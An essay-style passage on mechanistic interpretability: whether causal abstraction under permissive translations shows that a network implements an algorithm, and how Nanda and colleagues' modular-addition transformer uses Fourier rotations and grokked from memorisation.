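This freedom leads to an awkward case, which Geiger and colleagues construct. Their second circuit also has two intermediate variables. D1 compares the first pair, as B1 does, but nothing later depends on it. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and C copies D2. We can still translate this shortcut circuit into the three gates by setting B1 = D1 and B2 = XNOR(D1, D2).

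| First pair | Second pair | D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| same | mixed | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| mixed | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| mixed | mixed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The translation is reversible because every combination of D1 and D2 has its own combination of B1 and B2. It also gives B2 the right value in every row.

It even passes the earlier swap. The base input gives D1 = 1 and D2 = 0, which translates to B1 = 1 and B2 = 0. The source input has B1 = 0. Putting this value into the base run gives B1 = 0 and B2 = 0, which translates back to D1 = 0 and D2 = 1, so the circuit outputs "match". But D2 was 0 for both inputs. The 1 came from the translation, which computed the answer the three gates would give and wrote it into the variable that C copies. If the experimenter had copied only D1, the output would have stayed the same.

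The general interventions are even stranger, because the experimenter must add a comparison of the second pair that the circuit did not have. Holding B1 at 1 means fixing D1 at 1 and giving D2 a new rule, under which it compares A3 with A4 and ignores the first pair. Holding B1 at 0 means fixing D1 at 0 and making D2 return 1 when the second pair is mixed.

No variable in the shortcut circuit holds the result of comparing the two items in the second pair. An observer can work the result out, since if the first pair is the same and the pairs match, the second pair must be the same too, but then the observer is making the inference. Cummins's demand that the system do the work, and not the interpretation, fits this case well and implies that the circuit doesn't judge the second pair. The use condition gives a clearer reason for the same verdict. If someone removed D1, B2 would no longer have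 a value under the translation, but the circuit would still answer all 16 possible inputs correctly, so its success doesn't depend on B2.

This verdict treats D2 as a single step, so it depends on how finely we describe the mechanism. If D2 contained smaller parts, one of them might compare A3 with A4 and pass on the result, and then the circuit would judge the second pair, but it would not if D2 were a table of 16 answers.

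### Causal structure and represented items

The principle matches one mechanism with another, and Geiger and colleagues see it as a more exact version of Chalmers's idea that implementation mirrors causal structure. The mirroring condition instead concerns represented items such as shapes and faces. The variables in the three-gate model have the values 0 and 1, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't cover what these values stand for. The same model that describes a network comparing shapes and faces would also describe a lamp that lights when two pairs of switches match, so we can't tell what a network's states are about from finding these gates in it. The principle doesn't require any geometry either, so the states for "same" and "mixed" could be close together or far apart.

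The two conditions are both met once the inputs and outputs have content. If A3 and A4 stand for facial expressions and C stands for "match", it is natural to say that B2, which lies between them, represents whether the expressions are the same. Geiger and colleagues support this with three criteria: B2 carries information about whether the expressions are the same, the system uses that information in its answer, and B2 can misrepresent. If both faces are smiling and someone sets B2 to 0, the circuit treats the faces as different and gives the wrong answer. Each gate then performs an operation on represented items, which is step-by-step mirroring. Unlike the bare equation, causal abstraction without translation can also distinguish the three gates from a table of 16 answers, because the table has no states that could correspond to B1 and B2.

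For the shortcut circuit, Geiger and colleagues suggest that the vehicle for "the first pair is the same" could be the operation that sets B1 to 1, rather than a set of points in activation space. The circuit would count as representing sameness whenever performing this operation left its behaviour unchanged. They think this satisfies all three criteria. However, the circuit never performs the operation itself; an experimenter performs it on the circuit. The suggestion therefore fails if a vehicle has to be an internal state that produces behaviour, as Egan holds.

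### Matching any algorithm

The shortcut circuit is an example of a general problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if a network solves a task and a few other assumptions hold, any algorithm for the task is an abstraction of the network under some translation. The theorem covers interventions that set variables to values that some input, or some other permitted intervention, would produce.

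The result rests on five assumptions. First, the set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of all finite texts is. Second, different inputs must produce different states in every layer. Third, every layer must have, for each possible output, at least one state that would lead to it. Fourth, the network must be large enough, and arranged so that its units can be divided up to follow the order of the algorithm's steps. Fifth, the network must solve the task. Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable, and they prove that the second almost surely holds for transformers (the kind of network behind current language models) before training, if activations have unlimited precision. They acknowledge that the second and third can fail in some settings.

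The assumptions make the result less surprising. Since each state identifies its input, a translation can recover the input and then calculate the value of any variable in any algorithm. When a swap combines values from two inputs, the translation needs a state that makes the network give the algorithm's answer, and the third assumption guarantees that one exists. The translation of the shortcut circuit did this on a small scale. Newman's objection to Russell therefore applies here, unless we restrict which translations are allowed. The theorem also goes further than Putnam's argument, because it holds even when the translation must respect causes and interventions, a requirement that was supposed to block that argument.

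Sutter and colleagues tested how easily such translations can be learned. Their first network had three layers and received 16 numbers, four for each object in the hierarchical equality task. They compared it with three algorithms. The first computes both B1 and B2, the second compares only the first pair before giving the answer, and the third copies the first object into an intermediate variable and then computes the answer. The translations either selected individual units, applied a linear map such as a rotation, or applied a flexible non-linear map built as a reversible neural network.

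With linear maps, the accuracy for the first two algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where in the network the comparisons took place. With non-linear maps, both algorithms matched the network almost perfectly in every layer. The most flexible maps were more than 80 per cent accurate on networks with random connections that had never learned the task.

In a second set of experiments, they used four models from the Pythia family of language models and sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order in which the names recur and then chooses a name. Only the two larger models, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to all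 four models before training. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but a sufficiently complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly from the start.

The accuracy of the third algorithm for comparing pairs stayed near 50 per cent, about the level of guessing, whichever kind of map the researchers used. They think the network retained the first object but their non-linear map was not powerful enough to extract the variable. So the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but researchers may be unable to find it. The maps for the language models also failed when the test sentences contained different names from those used to train the map.

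### Which maps to allow

Many researchers already restrict themselves to linear maps. Downstream units can easily read information in linear form, and in the Pythia experiments the accuracy of linear maps followed the model's own progress much more closely than the accuracy of complex maps. The restriction also rules out the translation of the shortcut circuit. If we draw the four states of D1 and D2 as the corners of a square, the translation leaves the two corners with D1 = 1 in place and swaps the other two. No linear map can do this, because a linear map keeps opposite corners opposite.

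But networks do not have to store information linearly. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols, and found that the networks stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's magnitude. Allowing only linear maps could therefore miss a variable that a network uses. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, since strict limits on maps may exclude genuine structure and loose limits make the test trivial. They recommend linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise see no principled way to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

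Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that makes verbs agree in number with their subjects, with an added neuron that registers whether the subject is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything. Suppose its value is −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the value along another direction in the activation space is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. An experimenter takes the direction halfway between these two, at 45 degrees to each, and replaces the base subject's coordinate along it with the source subject's. If the base subject is "man" and the source subject is "woman", the swap adds half of the gender difference of 6 to the number value, which rises from −1 to 2. The model then changes "is" to "are", so it appears to use gender to choose the verb's number.

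Like D1 in the shortcut circuit, the useless neuron has a state that distinguishes the inputs but is connected to the output only by the experimenter's map. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also used linear maps to find such "parasite features" in language models with no added neuron, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful description, even if the maps are linear.

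*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) lists three partial remedies for contrived maps. Researchers can assign separate parts of the system to separate variables, penalise maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervene on several variables at once. The first remedy would exclude the translation of the shortcut circuit, because that translation uses D1 for both B1 and B2. Applied directly to individual units, though, it would also exclude the trained network, which is the best real example, because the units for the two comparisons overlap until someone rotates the space. To keep that example, the rule would have to allow rotation first.

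Geiger and colleagues give more weight to prediction. An explanation should let us predict what a system will do in untested circumstances. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing within each pair and then between pairs, we can expect the child to solve it with upward and downward arrows as well. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used linear maps to locate variables in language models and could then predict the models' behaviour on altered versions of a task, such as one that gave prices in a different currency. Sutter's complex maps failed on unfamiliar names, which suggests that this requirement can rule out some explanations. Those maps did generalise to new examples with familiar names, however, so the new inputs have to differ enough from the old ones.

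The three gates and the shortcut circuit are harder to tell apart by prediction. The translation is exact for all 16 inputs, and if earlier processing turns the arrows into values of A3 and A4, the shortcut circuit will handle them just as well. A difference would appear only if something changed inside the circuit, for example if a network had to learn a new standard for when two faces count as the same. With the three gates, only B2 would have to change, while the shortcut circuit would need a change to the step that produces every answer. Geiger and colleagues say that explaining this sort of behaviour requires knowing how the system learns, which abstraction under translation leaves out.

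One could also add a condition on content, as Shagrir's view would suggest, and require the intermediate states to represent what they stand for in the algorithm. This will not help if a state's content comes only from its causal role, because a contrived translation also assigns causal roles. The condition needs an independent source of content, such as what the state normally correlates with or what training selected it for. It must also restrict what counts as a vehicle, because the operations in the shortcut circuit can satisfy the criteria of information, use and misrepresentation.

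Finally, one could accept the theorem as harmless. Geiger and colleagues see something positive in it, since it shows that whenever a network solves a task, some ways of manipulating it correspond to the steps of a familiar algorithm. These manipulations are also modular, so changing one variable leaves the others as they were. If we want to explain only one precisely defined set of inputs and outputs, they find it hard to see what more we could demand, and they are inclined to treat abstraction under translation as both necessary and sufficient for implementation. They concede that the manipulations may be too complicated for anyone to find or carry out.

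This position is reasonable as a claim about control but too permissive as an account of what a circuit computes. If every network that solves the task implements every suitable algorithm for it, saying that a network compares the pairs separately adds almost nothing to saying that it gets the answers right. For large enough networks, step-by-step mirroring would amount to input-output mirroring. A defender of the mirroring condition therefore needs to limit the maps. Linear maps together with a test for idle states seem the best available choice, though they may miss structure that a network stores in other ways.

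### Telling mechanisms apart by experiment

Researchers can test whether two networks work in the same way without naming the algorithm either one uses. Sun and Toneva (2026) do this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* by comparing the networks' internal representations. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, four that sort the list and two that count its elements, and made 100 networks for each procedure. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity was 0.43 among the four sorting procedures but 0.01 between sorting and counting. All the networks were at least 96 per cent accurate, so performance doesn't explain the difference. The method measures how well a linear map turns one network's representations into another's, so it too relies on linearity.

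He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, ask which claims about mechanism a finite number of experiments can establish. Their central quantity is the information distance D*. It measures how much an average trial, under the best choice of experiments, helps to distinguish the actual mechanism from the closest one that would make the claim false. If D* is zero, no number of trials can certify the claim. If it is positive, an experimenter who accepts an error probability of α needs on average at least

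log(1/α) / D*

trials for a procedure that is sure to certify the claim. With α = 0.05 and D* = 0.01, for instance, this is about 300.

Behaviour alone can leave D* at zero. He and colleagues describe a recurrent network and a simple chain whose outputs have exactly the same probabilities for every input at a given delay. Recording one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four units does so in about four. The three gates and the shortcut circuit also give the same 16 answers, but overwriting the first comparison changes the answer in the three gates and not in the shortcut circuit.

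He and his colleagues applied the theory to circuits, using interchange interventions to find the smallest set of components that carries a task variable. They trained 30 recurrent networks to report whether a sequence of binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the smallest sufficient set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters, they registered claims about circuits and about a mechanism for refusing requests, along with how much work they expected it would take to certify each claim. They certified 220 of the 223 claims by experiment, 89 per cent of them within the predicted range of work.

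The circuit claims concern how many components carry a variable, given a fixed list of components and a fixed way of swapping their activations. They don't identify the algorithm the components carry out. To show that a network uses the three gates, an experimenter would first have to fix which maps are permitted. If every reversible map were allowed and Sutter's assumptions held, any network that solved the task would count as using the gates, so no result could refute the claim that it does.

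## Modular addition by rotation on circles

Linear maps are also enough to find the algorithm in a network that does arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113 and concluded that it works much like the dial, giving each number an angle, adding the angles, and converting the result back to a number. Nobody designed the network to use this method. It was trained only to produce correct sums, which a complete lookup table could also have produced.

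### The network and its training

There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs (a, b) of whole numbers from 0 to 112. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 per cent of them, about 3,800, and kept the rest for testing. Each input consists of a, b and an equals sign. Each number enters as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 at the number's position.

The network has one layer. It first maps each number to an embedding, a learned vector of 128 activations. Four attention heads then move information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign. There, 512 neurons each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace it with 0 if it is negative. A final set of weights turns the neurons' activations into 113 scores, one for each possible answer, and the network's answer is the one with the highest score.

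Training also included weight decay, which favours smaller weights. The network first memorised the training pairs, and its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent only after about 10,000 passes through the data. It could then answer some 8,900 sums outside the training data, which a table of the training pairs could not do.

### From numbers to angles and back

The procedure Nanda and colleagues found, which they call the Fourier multiplication algorithm, begins by placing each number on a circle. Let k be a whole number, called the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The number a then has coordinates (cos(wa), sin(wa)). With k = 1, each number is 360/113 degrees (about 3.19) further around the circle than the one before, and 113 steps make a full turn.

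The network then has to find the point for a + b from the points for a and b. It can do this by multiplying and adding their coordinates, because of two standard identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

Finally, the network compares this point with the point for each candidate answer c. The score is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

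Geometrically, this rotates the summed angle back by the angle for c and measures how close the result is to zero. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when a + b and c differ by a multiple of 113.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use 55 + 71 as their example. The ordinary sum is 126, and subtracting 113 leaves 13. On the circle with k = 1, 55 sits at 175.2 degrees and 71 at 226.2 degrees, so their coordinates are (−0.997, 0.083) and (−0.692, −0.722). The first identity gives

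(−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.750,

and the second gives 0.662. These are the coordinates of a point at 41.4 degrees, where 13 sits. The two angles add up to 401.4 degrees, but the coordinates are the same after a full turn, so the network never has to subtract 113.

### Why one circle is not enough

On this circle 13 scores 1, but 12 and 14 are only 3.19 degrees away and score 0.9985. A transformer exponentiates its scores to get probabilities, so the ratio of two probabilities depends on the difference between their scores. To make 13 a hundred times more probable than 12, the network would have to multiply all its scores by about 3,000. Weight decay works against the large weights this would require.

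A higher frequency does not solve the problem. With k = 2 every step is twice as large, and the score for 12 and 14 falls to 0.994. But the score has a second peak halfway round, at 69.5, so 69 and 70 each score 0.9985. Beckmann and Queloz say that at frequency k the network in effect adds modulo 113/k. This is only approximately true, because 113 is prime and 113/k is therefore not a whole number for any k between 2 and 112. As a result, 13 keeps the highest score. All these frequencies produce the same 113 scores and differ only in which answers get them, so the best wrong answer always scores 0.9985.

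Adding the scores from several frequencies works because a wrong answer that is close to the correct one on one circle is usually far from it on another. The main network in the 2023 experiments used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows how some candidates for 55 + 71 score on each circle if all five circles have equal weight. The sums come from unrounded scores.

| Frequency | 13 | 12 or 14 | 5 or 21 | 29 or 110 |
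|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.37 | −0.99 | 0.96 |
| 41 | 1 | −0.65 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| 42 | 1 | −0.69 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.97 | −0.42 | −0.65 |
| Sum | 5 | −1.97 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

On the first circle, 5 and 21 score almost as high as 13, but on the second they are nearly opposite 13. Overall, 13 scores 5, and the next highest are 29 and 110, at 2.59 each. Multiplying the scores by about 2 now makes 13 a hundred times more probable than either of them. The trained network has its own weight for each frequency, so its margins differ from these.

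### The correspondence in symbols

Let R(a) be the rotation by the angle wa. Rotating by the angle for b and then by the angle for a has the same effect as rotating once by the angle for a + b:

R(a)R(b) = R(a + b).

Because w × 113 is a whole number of turns, R(113) is the same as R(0), and the addition on the right is automatically modulo 113. If the interpretation I assigns the number a to the rotation R(a), then

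I(R(a)R(b)) = I(R(a)) + I(R(b)) modulo 113.

This is the equation for mirroring, with rotations as the vehicles and performing one after the other as the transition. The interpretation is one-to-one for every frequency from 1 to 112, again because 113 is prime. With a modulus of 112 and a frequency of 14, the number 8 would correspond to a full turn and share its angle with 0. Each of these circles has 112 readings that make all its sums true, just as the dial had four.

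On the circle for frequency 14, any two pairs of numbers with the same difference modulo 113 are separated by the same angle, which is the relation that addition needs. Unlike on a clock face, numbers that are close together on this circle are not necessarily close in counting order. The nearest neighbours of 13, for example, are 5 and 21, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is one short of 113.

### Which steps mirror addition

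The network as a whole has input-output mirroring, since it gives the right answer for practically every pair. The embeddings have geometric mirroring before the network has added anything. The activations of the 512 neurons also have it, with a pair of directions for the summed angle at each frequency. These directions are in a different activation space from the embeddings, so the network, unlike the dial, cannot directly use its result as the first number of another sum.

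Whether the circuit mirrors addition step by step depends on what counts as a step. If the attention heads and the neurons together count as one step, that step takes the points for a and b to the point for a + b, and the final weights then compare this point with every c. Both steps correspond to operations on numbers, but the first has parts that do not. A product such as cos(wa) cos(wb) does not stand for a number, whereas the dial passes through a correct partial sum at every notch.

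The attention heads form some of these products in a surprising way. Suppose a head gives the material from a the weight 0.5 + d and the material from b the weight 0.5 − d, where d is proportional to h(a) − h(b) and h is a wave. If the head copies the values v(a) and v(b) of another wave with the same frequency, its output is

0.5(v(a) + v(b)) + d(v(a) − v(b)).

Multiplying out the last term gives products the identities need, such as h(a)v(b), along with extra ones, such as h(a)v(a). Two of the four heads work roughly like this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two have weights that balance each other, and together they only strengthen the signals at the five frequencies.

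The products for the other three frequencies must therefore come from the neurons. It is not obvious how a neuron that adds up its inputs and sets negative totals to zero could multiply. Nanda and colleagues showed that the outputs of most neurons are close to formulas containing the right products, but this describes what the neurons produce better than how they produce it. Later papers that revise this part of the 2023 account include *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* by He, Wang and colleagues (2025) and *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues.

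### Evidence from the weights

Finding waves in a network's weights means little by itself, because any list of 113 numbers is the sum of a constant and waves at 56 frequencies. A random embedding would contain all 56. In the trained network, only six frequencies have any real strength in the embedding, and the later stages make significant use of only five. A cosine and a sine for each of those five frequencies reproduce the final weights, which map neurons to scores, with an error of under 0.55 per cent of the map's size.

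The neurons' activations match the identities closely. Along the direction that the final weights read as the cosine for frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues measured

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb).

The identity requires two coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and the network's are almost equal in size. A single cosine or sine of the summed angle explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variance in the activations along each of the ten directions.

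Nanda and colleagues then tested the complete formula. The network produces 113 × 113 × 113 scores, more than 1.4 million, one for each combination of input pair and candidate answer. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)), with only their five coefficients fitted, explained 95 per cent of the variance in these scores. This fit is impressive because a table of arbitrary answers would have no such short description.

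### Removing and replacing parts

The researchers also ran ablations, which remove part of a network's activity to see how its performance changes. They measured performance mainly by the loss, which falls as the network gives more probability to the right answer. The intact network's loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ means that it gives the wrong answers a combined probability of about one in 4 million on average. Guessing evenly among the 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

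| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the terms for the summed angle in the neurons | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activations | 5.27 |

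Without the ten directions, the network does worse than guessing. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not. The 433 neurons in the second row are those for which a single-frequency formula explained over 85 per cent of the variance. The other 79 fit the account less well.

Several of these changes improve the network, which shows that the discarded activity does not help with the task. But that activity is still part of the trained network, so an idealised version that adds angles perfectly is a good but inexact description of the real circuit.

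The result held in four further training runs with the same design. Each network used three or four key frequencies, which differed from run to run, and removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. Nanda and colleagues also varied the share of training pairs, the number of layers and the modulus. They trained 21 such networks with weight decay, and in 20 of them the cosine formula explained between 84 and 99 per cent of the variance in the scores. The remaining network had learned from 80 per cent of the pairs and used only two frequencies. It was more than 99.95 per cent accurate, but the formula explained only 64 per cent of the variance in its scores. They count it as another variant of the algorithm, though the evidence for this network is clearly weaker.

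### Whether the network uses the circles

Removing a frequency shows that the network needs the information stored there, but not that it relies on the arrangement of the numbers around the circle. If the card with angles for codes had its angles blotted out, for example, nobody could find the right cell, even though the table makes no use of the distances between its codes.

Swapping the embeddings of two numbers would not show whether the network adds angles or looks up answers in a table either. Suppose an experimenter swaps the embeddings of 55 and 71. If the network adds angles, it will now answer 55 + 1 with 72. But a table that uses embeddings to find its rows would also return 72, because it would go to the row for 71. The earlier swap on the dial and the card was informative because the experimenter could rewrite the card's cells to match, which is much harder to do inside a trained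 network.

The replacement experiments are better evidence. Nanda and colleagues kept only the terms for the summed angle, which removed all other information about a and b from the neurons. Pairs with the same sum became indistinguishable at this stage, except for any contribution that bypassed the neurons, yet the loss fell by 77 per cent. The final weights can therefore work from the angle of the sum alone. The same replacement would erase the entries of a table that stored each pair separately.

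This experiment also bears on success relevance, the second part of the use condition. When the researchers kept only these terms, the network corresponded more closely to addition and performed better. Its answers were already almost all correct, so the gain was in its confidence. Nobody had compared performance in this way in the example of capital cities.

A more direct test would use an angle that does not correspond to any number. If the network composes rotations, turning the point for 55 halfway towards the point for 56 on all five circles should make it score 13 and 14 equally when it adds 71. The table hypothesis does not predict this, because a table has no entry for such an input. The experimenter would have to turn all the circles together, because turning only the circle for frequency 14, even by a full step, would lower the score for 13 from 5 to 4.71 in the equal-weight calculation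 above, while 14 would still score −1.68. The answer would not change, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the angle on that circle did not matter.

The network can use the circles and still contain tables. Its embedding is a table with one row for each number. Nanda and colleagues point out that an attention head's score for a is also a stored value, because the token at the other end is always the equals sign. But these tables have 113 entries, and none of them holds a sum. Someone using the dial needs the same kind of information, because they have to know where each numeral is before turning the pointer.

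### One-hot inputs and the choice of waves

The input format partly explains why a network trained on sums learns to use sines and cosines. Each number enters as a 1 in one of 113 positions, so the input does not represent 55 as larger than 54. The network has to give its highest score to the output position for the correct answer. Some readers have therefore objected that describing the network as adding a and b is misleading.

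To see what the task looks like in this format, let δₐ(t) be 1 when t = a and 0 otherwise. The list for the sum is then

δₐ₊ᵦ(t) = Σₛ δₐ(t − s) δᵦ(s),

where the subscript β stands for b. Only the term with s = b contributes, and it is 1 only if t − b = a. Mathematicians call this operation a convolution. A Fourier transform rewrites a list as a combination of waves, and it turns any convolution into a separate multiplication at each frequency. It is essentially the only change of coordinates that does this for all convolutions at once. Since a network's weights are well suited to changing coordinates, the waves are a natural choice for this task.

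The objection correctly explains why the waves are less surprising than they first appear, but it does not show that the network fails to use them. It also makes the circular arrangement more significant. Any two different one-hot vectors are the same distance apart, so the researchers did not build a circle into the input, or any information about which numbers are neighbours. The network had to learn the arrangement from the sums it was trained on.

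The format doesn't fully explain the circles either. Ordinary addition, without wrapping round, is also a convolution on one-hot vectors, yet it would be natural for a network to place the numbers along a line by size and add the sizes. If networks do this, the waves depend on the wrapping as well as the format. The two tasks can be hard to separate, because addition modulo 113 and ordinary addition give the same answers when no sum in the data exceeds 112. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which examines networks trained on other operations, describes Fourier transforms as elegant but specific to modular addition.

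The one-hot format also limits what we can say the network has learned about numbers. Multiplying every label by 14 before training would change the order of the one-hot positions but leave training otherwise the same. The task doesn't require the network to treat 71 as larger than 55. The circles capture how 113 items combine under addition, which is all the task relation requires.

### Does the circuit grasp a principle?

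Beckmann and Queloz draw a stronger conclusion from the same experiments. They hold that a model has "principled understanding" when it stops relying on memorised facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. The addition network is one of their striking examples. Its circuit rests on true geometry, brings all the sums under one rule, is smaller than the set of stored cases it replaces, and answers new sums correctly. In their view, it therefore functionally satisfies the main conditions that philosophers have proposed for explanatory understanding.

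The dial makes this conclusion harder to accept. It also relies on true facts about angles, and its one mechanism covers every sum, including sums nobody has tried. Yet few people would say the dial understands addition modulo 5. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the dial never had a store of cases to compress, because its maker worked out the rule and built it in, whereas the network learned its rule from examples.

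It is reasonable to insist on this difference, but doing so makes understanding depend on the network's history. Someone could copy the trained weights by hand into a new network, which would compute the same rotations without having learned anything. If the copy understands addition, then understanding does not require learning, and the dial is a problem again. If the copy does not understand addition, then computing the rotations is not enough for understanding. The claim that the network computes addition modulo 113 avoids this problem, because both networks map the angles of the addends to the angle of the sum.

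Beckmann and Queloz qualify their claim by calling the network's understanding "crystallised", because the circuit stays fixed after training and does not adapt to new kinds of problem. As a second qualification, they see the five circles as a small example of something common in language models, where many mechanisms run in parallel and combine to produce the output. The circles all follow the same rule at different frequencies, but in a large language model, they argue, the mechanisms behind one answer can range from general procedures to memorised fragments of the training data.

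## Memorised addition tables and mixed arithmetic in language models

The addition network had no circles at first. It memorised its training sums and learned to answer new ones only much later, a delayed improvement known as grokking. The early and late networks have the same layers and training data, so they are almost a matched pair for examining whether a memorised table computes addition.

### How the circles replaced the memorised answers

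Nanda and colleagues tracked the change with two measures, both based on the five frequencies that the finished network uses. For the excluded loss, they removed those frequencies from the network's scores and measured its loss on the training sums. Removing them should spoil answers that come from the circles but not memorised answers, which are spread over many frequencies. For the restricted loss, they kept only a constant and the terms for the summed angle at the five frequencies. This shows how well the network would do using only the circles.

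| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training data) | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During memorisation, the network learned its training sums without relying on the five frequencies. During circuit formation, its answers to those sums stayed right but depended more and more on the circles. It still got new sums wrong, presumably because the memorised material was adding its own scores to those from the circles. Its accuracy on new sums didn't jump until the cleanup phase, when it lost most of that material.

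Weight decay seems to drive the change, because the circles produce the answers with smaller weights than memorisation needs. With less weight decay the networks took much longer to generalise, and without it or some similar pressure they never did. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Varma and colleagues used this idea to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when training continues on far fewer examples. Their experiments confirmed the prediction.

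The two measures depend on hindsight, because calculating them at epoch 1,400 would have required knowing which frequencies the network would end up using. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the improvement would come. A low excluded loss shows only that the early network did not use those five frequencies, not what it did use. In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked at the early stage more directly, in a 48-layer transformer trained on arithmetic modulo 97. Its number embeddings formed a disordered cloud while it was memorising and a ring after it had generalised. They also sorted the weights into four equal groups by value and estimated how simple a program could generate the pattern. The pattern became much simpler as the network generalised. A uniform shrinking of the weights can't explain this, because it would leave every weight in the same group.

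### Does the early network add?

Suppose 55 + 71 is one of the training sums and 55 + 72 is not. The early network answers 13 to the first, but it will probably get the second wrong. Its answer to one sum does not seem to constrain its answer to another. If the training data had given 55 + 71 as 20, the network could have memorised that too, without changing its other answers.

The training sums also fit a huge number of operations besides addition. About 8,900 pairs are not in the training data, and each could have any of 113 answers, so the number of complete tables that agree with the training data has more than 18,000 digits. Only one of these tables is addition modulo 113. The early network gives a definite answer for every pair, but its full table differs from that one. It therefore fails even input-output mirroring, so we can deny that it computes addition modulo 113 without making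 any claim about its inner steps.

Memorising sums doesn't amount to computing addition on those sums. We say that a pocket calculator adds, although it can't handle numbers too long for its display, because we can state that limit without knowing any of its answers. The early network's limit is just the list of pairs that happened to be in its training data. If we allowed lists like that, any device that was ever right would compute addition on the occasions when it was right.

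The matched pair therefore doesn't show whether the procedure matters. The late network differs from the early one in both procedure and accuracy, and the difference in accuracy is enough to explain why only the late one adds. To test this, we have to compare the late network with a complete table of all 12,769 sums, which makes no mistakes.

There is a good case that the complete table computes, because tables are ordinary parts of computing devices. The IBM 1620, introduced in 1959, found the sum of two digits by looking it up in memory. It combined this small table with a general procedure for carrying, but the look-ups were still part of how it added. Programmers also often store a function's values when that is faster than working them out each time, and we still say the program computes the function.

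### Block's machine

The best-known argument against tables concerns intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation of a fixed length, say an hour. Its programmers have already written a sensible reply to every possible opening message, then to everything the other person could type next, and so on until the time runs out. The number of possible messages is finite, so the table of replies is too. The machine would respond sensibly in any possible conversation, but Block concludes that it is not intelligent. He infers that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

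A complete addition table resembles this machine, since it too would have correctly answered questions it was never asked. But Block's conclusion does not extend to computing, because his machine still takes in a transcript and produces the reply assigned to it. We can deny that it is intelligent while accepting that it computes which reply to give. The argument bears more directly on Beckmann and Queloz's claim that the late network understands addition, because understanding, like intelligence, may well depend on how a system gets its answers.

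Some critics reply that the fault of Block's machine lies in its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. Another reply is that the machine would be too large to build. A Harvard blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), defends the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation, and cites its author's paper "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines". Block can accept that nobody could build his machine, because he needs it to be possible only in principle. For addition, though, size matters in practice. A table for all pairs of 40-digit numbers would need about 10^80 cells, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a device that reliably adds such numbers must have a more general procedure. A table could easily hold only 12,769 sums, so getting them all right is not evidence of such a procedure.

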